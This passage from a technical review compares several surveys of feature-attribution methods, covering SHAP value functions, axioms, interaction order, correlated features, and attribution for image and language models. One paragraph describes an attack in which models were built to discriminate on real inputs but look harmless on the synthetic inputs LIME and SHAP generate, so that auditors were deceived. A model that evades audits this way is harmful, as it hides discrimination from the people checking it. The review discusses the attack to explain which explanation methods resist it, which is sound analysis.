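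The 2021 judgments on sensitivity and symmetry therefore fit SHAP under the conditional rule. Enouen and Liu note that the original SHAP paper defined its value function with this rule and introduced the simpler rules as approximations. With a fixed baseline, SHAP satisfies both axioms. The marginal average always gives an unused feature a score of zero, but it can break the symmetry axiom if the model has interactions and the two features being compared relate differently to a third.

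The verdict on linearity is harder to explain. For a given dataset, the average output of two models added together is the sum of their average outputs under each of the three averaging rules, so the Shapley value is always linear in the model. The verdict might refer to software instead. Enouen and Liu report that KernelSHAP, the original program for estimating SHAP values, added a small penalty that favours scores of zero, which makes the estimates nonlinear. If the penalty lowers each positive score by 0.5, but not below zero, a feature that should score 0.3 in each of two models gets zero in both, but gets 0.1 (0.6 minus 0.5) when the models are added together.

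That explanation would not cover Shapley-Taylor, which does not use the penalty. Another possibility is that "no" sometimes means "not shown". According to a table footnote that seems to refer to the Shapley interaction index and two versions of contextual decomposition, the papers on those methods do not show whether the axioms apply. Tsang and colleagues may have treated Shapley-Taylor similarly, since they see its restriction to binary features as a serious weakness. With a fixed baseline, however, this restriction has no effect, because the calculation uses only two values for each feature, its actual value and its baseline value. Even a continuous feature such as temperature is then effectively binary.

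The table by Sarpong and Commey has the opposite fault. They justify the Shapley value's marks for linearity and symmetry by citing Shapley's axioms for games, although the columns are about models. The marks are right for a fixed baseline, but the mark for unused features is wrong under the conditional rule, as the example above shows. Elsewhere in the survey, they insist that researchers state which value function they used, and a table of axioms should state it too, with a separate row for SHAP under each rule.

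### Archipelago's six passes

In the 2021 table, Archipelago is the only method that satisfies all six axioms. One of them, Set Attribution, comes from the paper that introduced Archipelago. According to a footnote, Integrated Gradients can also satisfy this axiom under specific conditions, presumably by adding up the scores within each group.

SHAP with a fixed baseline can satisfy Set Attribution in the same way. For 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ + 5x₃, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, the SHAP values are 4, 5 and 5. The first two sum to 9, which is the change in the part of the model that uses x₁ and x₂, and the third equals the change in the part that uses x₃. The analyst has to know the groups in advance, but Archipelago's scores also depend on a separate step to find them.

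Archipelago also satisfies completeness and linearity only under certain conditions. Completeness can fail if the detection step leaves interacting features in separate groups. Linearity requires using the same groups for two models and their sum, but the detection step may choose different groups for each.

With a fixed baseline and known groups, SHAP and Archipelago both satisfy all six axioms, so the table gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It also can't show that either method is faithful. Deng and colleagues stress that violating such a principle makes a method suspect, but a method that satisfies them all can still mislead.

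Deng and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Shapley value, partly because it satisfies "all major faithfulness principles". They also count how many of their seven general formulas can express each method, and they treat a high count as a sign of theoretical soundness. The Shapley value fits five and Integrated Gradients fits four. They concede that this doesn't guarantee faithfulness in practice, and the number of ways to write a score is weak evidence that a user can answer their question with it.

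### Should explanations stop at pairs?

Tsang and colleagues give a practical reason why additive models such as GA2M stop at pairs. Pairs can be plotted as heat maps, which keeps the model almost fully interpretable, but larger interactions have no equally simple plot. Because larger interactions still matter, Tsang and colleagues call for better ways to show them.

Enouen and Liu add an older reason, the expense of running trials. In twentieth-century farm and factory experiments, every extra combination of treatments required more trials, so researchers often assumed that interactions of three or more factors were zero. For modern models, their draft describes a gradual trade-off in which each higher order of interaction lets a model represent more functions but makes it harder to interpret.

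The interaction order that gives the best accuracy depends partly on the dataset. It need not be two, and it is not always the highest. Enouen and Liu describe SALSA, a 2016 method that fits additive models with interactions up to any chosen order. On some datasets it was the most accurate method, because it was more flexible than a model with one curve per feature and less prone to fitting noise than a model without restrictions.

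Deng and colleagues criticise Shapley methods for overlooking higher-order interactions, and they do not propose stopping at pairs. This conflicts less with the 2021 argument than it seems to. Lou's GA2M describes a whole model, so it has to show how an interaction varies across all values of its features. The methods Deng and colleagues discuss explain one prediction at a time, and for one prediction even an interaction among five words is a single number.

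For single predictions, the main difficulty is the number of possible sets of features. Research from Zhang's group suggests limiting the list by the strength of each set's effect instead of the number of features in the set. In the earlier experiment with ten words per sentence, about 30 to 50 sets of words had strong effects, while an explanation that stops at pairs has 55 scores. The two lists are similar in length, but the list of strong sets can include a triple as one item, while an explanation limited to pairs has to divide the triple's effect among smaller sets or leave it out. Listing the strong sets works less well for some models, which have hundreds of equally strong effects.

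The order of an interaction also depends on what counts as a feature. If each word in "not very good" is a feature, the phrase may contain a three-way interaction. If "very good" is one feature, the same effect becomes a two-way interaction, and if the whole phrase is one feature, it becomes a main effect. In their checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state whether their features are pixels, image regions, words or something else. Without that information, a claim that pairwise interactions are enough has no clear meaning.

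The surveys make mistakes about pairs as well. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley-Taylor index of order two as a way to approximate Integrated Hessians by sampling sets of features. But the two methods give different answers even when no sampling is needed, as shown earlier by the pair in x₁x₂, where their scores were 1 and ½.

### What misleads readers most?

Tsang and colleagues consider the neglect of interactions the main shortcoming of popular methods. Enouen and Liu also emphasise interactions, but they warn most strongly about correlated features. They write that ignoring which inputs can occur together leads to "catastrophically irrelevant explanations". Sarpong and Commey blame unstated assumptions. They list eight ways attributions fail, including sensitivity to the baseline, correlated features, unrealistic inputs and causal misreadings, but they do not list interactions.

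To show the scale of the problem, Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Before concluding that two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that the methods explain the same output and features, use the same baseline and value function, and have small sampling errors. These checks are sensible, but the low correlations do not show which problem caused them. Two methods can also differ because they divide interactions differently, as the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients do for x₁²x₂.

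Sarpong and Commey also cite the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. But the theorem is about whether scores show how the output responds to small changes in a feature, and it would still hold if everyone used the same method.

Each of the three problems can mislead a reader without the other two:

- **Unstated assumptions.** For x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), the scores are 1 and 1 with a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 with a baseline of (1, 0). The model has no interactions and the features can be independent, but a reader who doesn't know the baseline cannot interpret the scores.
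- **Feature dependence.** In the example with a copied feature, the model has no interactions and the table states the rule for each row. A reader can still take the copy's score of ¼ to mean that the model uses it.
- **Interactions.** With independent features and a stated baseline of zero, x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 still have identical scores at (1, 1), although removing a feature affects them differently.

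The last case shows a gap in Sarpong and Commey's checklist. Its ten items cover the model, the features, the baseline, the value function, the sampling method, the axioms and several kinds of test, but not whether the features interact. A researcher could supply everything on the list and the reader still couldn't tell the two models apart. An eleventh item, such as the error of a purely additive approximation, would help.

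None of the surveys measures how often each problem leads people to a wrong conclusion, so their rankings are matters of judgement. Stating the assumptions is by far the easiest remedy, but it does not replace the other two. It has to come first because an interaction score has no clear meaning without a value function.

### A real conflict over correlated features

The surveys give opposite advice on which average to use when features are correlated. For tree models, Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal average by default, supplemented by the conditional average if the correlation is meaningful. Enouen and Liu are convinced by the argument against ever using the marginal average for correlated features. They challenge supporters of the marginal average to name which of their favourite datasets have independent features.

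Part of this conflict comes from asking different questions. Enouen and Liu distinguish explanations that are true to the model from those that are true to the data, and blame confusion between the two for many unnecessary debates. If a lender's model uses income and ignores a closely correlated feature, rent, someone debugging the model wants rent to score zero. Someone studying what predicts missed repayments may want rent to get a nonzero score. A default scoring rule still has to favour one of these users.

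Deng and colleagues report a theoretical result by Lin and colleagues that complicates the choice between a fixed baseline, the marginal average and the conditional average. The conditional average has a weaker guarantee than the other two that scores will stay stable under small changes to the input. It has a stronger guarantee when the model itself changes, because it uses only realistic inputs, so changes in how the model treats other inputs do not affect the scores.

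The second kind of stability matters if someone wants to deceive an auditor. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on LIME and SHAP in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the unrealistic inputs that the explanation methods created, so the explanations looked harmless. An explanation method that used only realistic inputs would be harder to fool in this way, but the analyst would first have to estimate which inputs are realistic.

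The surveys also disagree about what TreeSHAP, a fast program for tree models, calculates in one of its two settings. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as an empirical conditional average, but Enouen and Liu say it is neither the marginal nor the conditional average when features are dependent. Enouen and Liu's view is supported by a simple case in which a tree splits only on x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. The true conditional average gives the two features equal scores, but TreeSHAP gives x₂ a score of zero because x₂ never appears in the tree. An analyst who selects this setting to account for correlation may therefore not get scores based on the conditional average.

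### Tables, images and language

Enouen and Liu mainly consider data whose features already mean something, such as a patient's age or the temperature outside. A doctor can assess an interaction between age and blood pressure, but an interaction between two pixels usually can't be assessed this way because the same pixels show different things in different photographs. Tsang and colleagues note that methods for images work with larger segments instead, partly because testing every pair of pixels would take too long.

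Deng and colleagues address deep networks for images and text, so they cover failures that would not arise for a method that only runs the model and records its output. For example, some attribution methods pass scores backwards through a network, redistributing them at each layer with a matrix that has no negative entries. Deng and colleagues report a proof by Sixt and colleagues that multiplying many such matrices pushes the scores towards one fixed pattern.

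Suppose a small network has two units per layer, and each layer keeps 60% of a unit's score in place and moves 40% to the other unit. If all the score starts at the first unit, the split after five layers is 50.016% to 49.984%. If it starts at the second unit, the split is reversed. If the two starting units stand for "cat" and "dog", a heat map made this way looks nearly the same whichever class it is meant to explain. This failure doesn't involve interactions or correlated features, and there is little reason for a survey of tabular methods to cover it.

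The surveys disagree about attention weights in language models, the numbers that determine how much each word in a transformer draws on the others. Deng and colleagues suggest that explanations based on attention or Shapley values often suit transformers better than methods designed for image networks. Sarpong and Commey consider attention at best a partial explanation, because different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction. Enouen and Liu also report continuing doubts about the faithfulness of attention. The objection is strong if the aim is to find which words the output depends on, because that requires changing the words and observing the output.

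Sarpong and Commey treat attribution for large language models as an open problem. These models output a sequence of words instead of one number, so the researcher has to choose what to explain, such as the probability of the next word or the correctness of the whole answer. The researcher also has to choose the features, which could be parts of words, sentences, retrieved documents or worked examples in the prompt. Each choice defines a different function with its own interactions.

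Both 2026 surveys leave out most of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal parts of a network. Enouen and Liu briefly review its main techniques but prefer what they call "more enduring approaches", while Sarpong and Commey exclude it because it answers a different question. An interaction score can show that "not" reverses the effect of "good" on a prediction, but finding where in the network this happens requires examining its layers and units.
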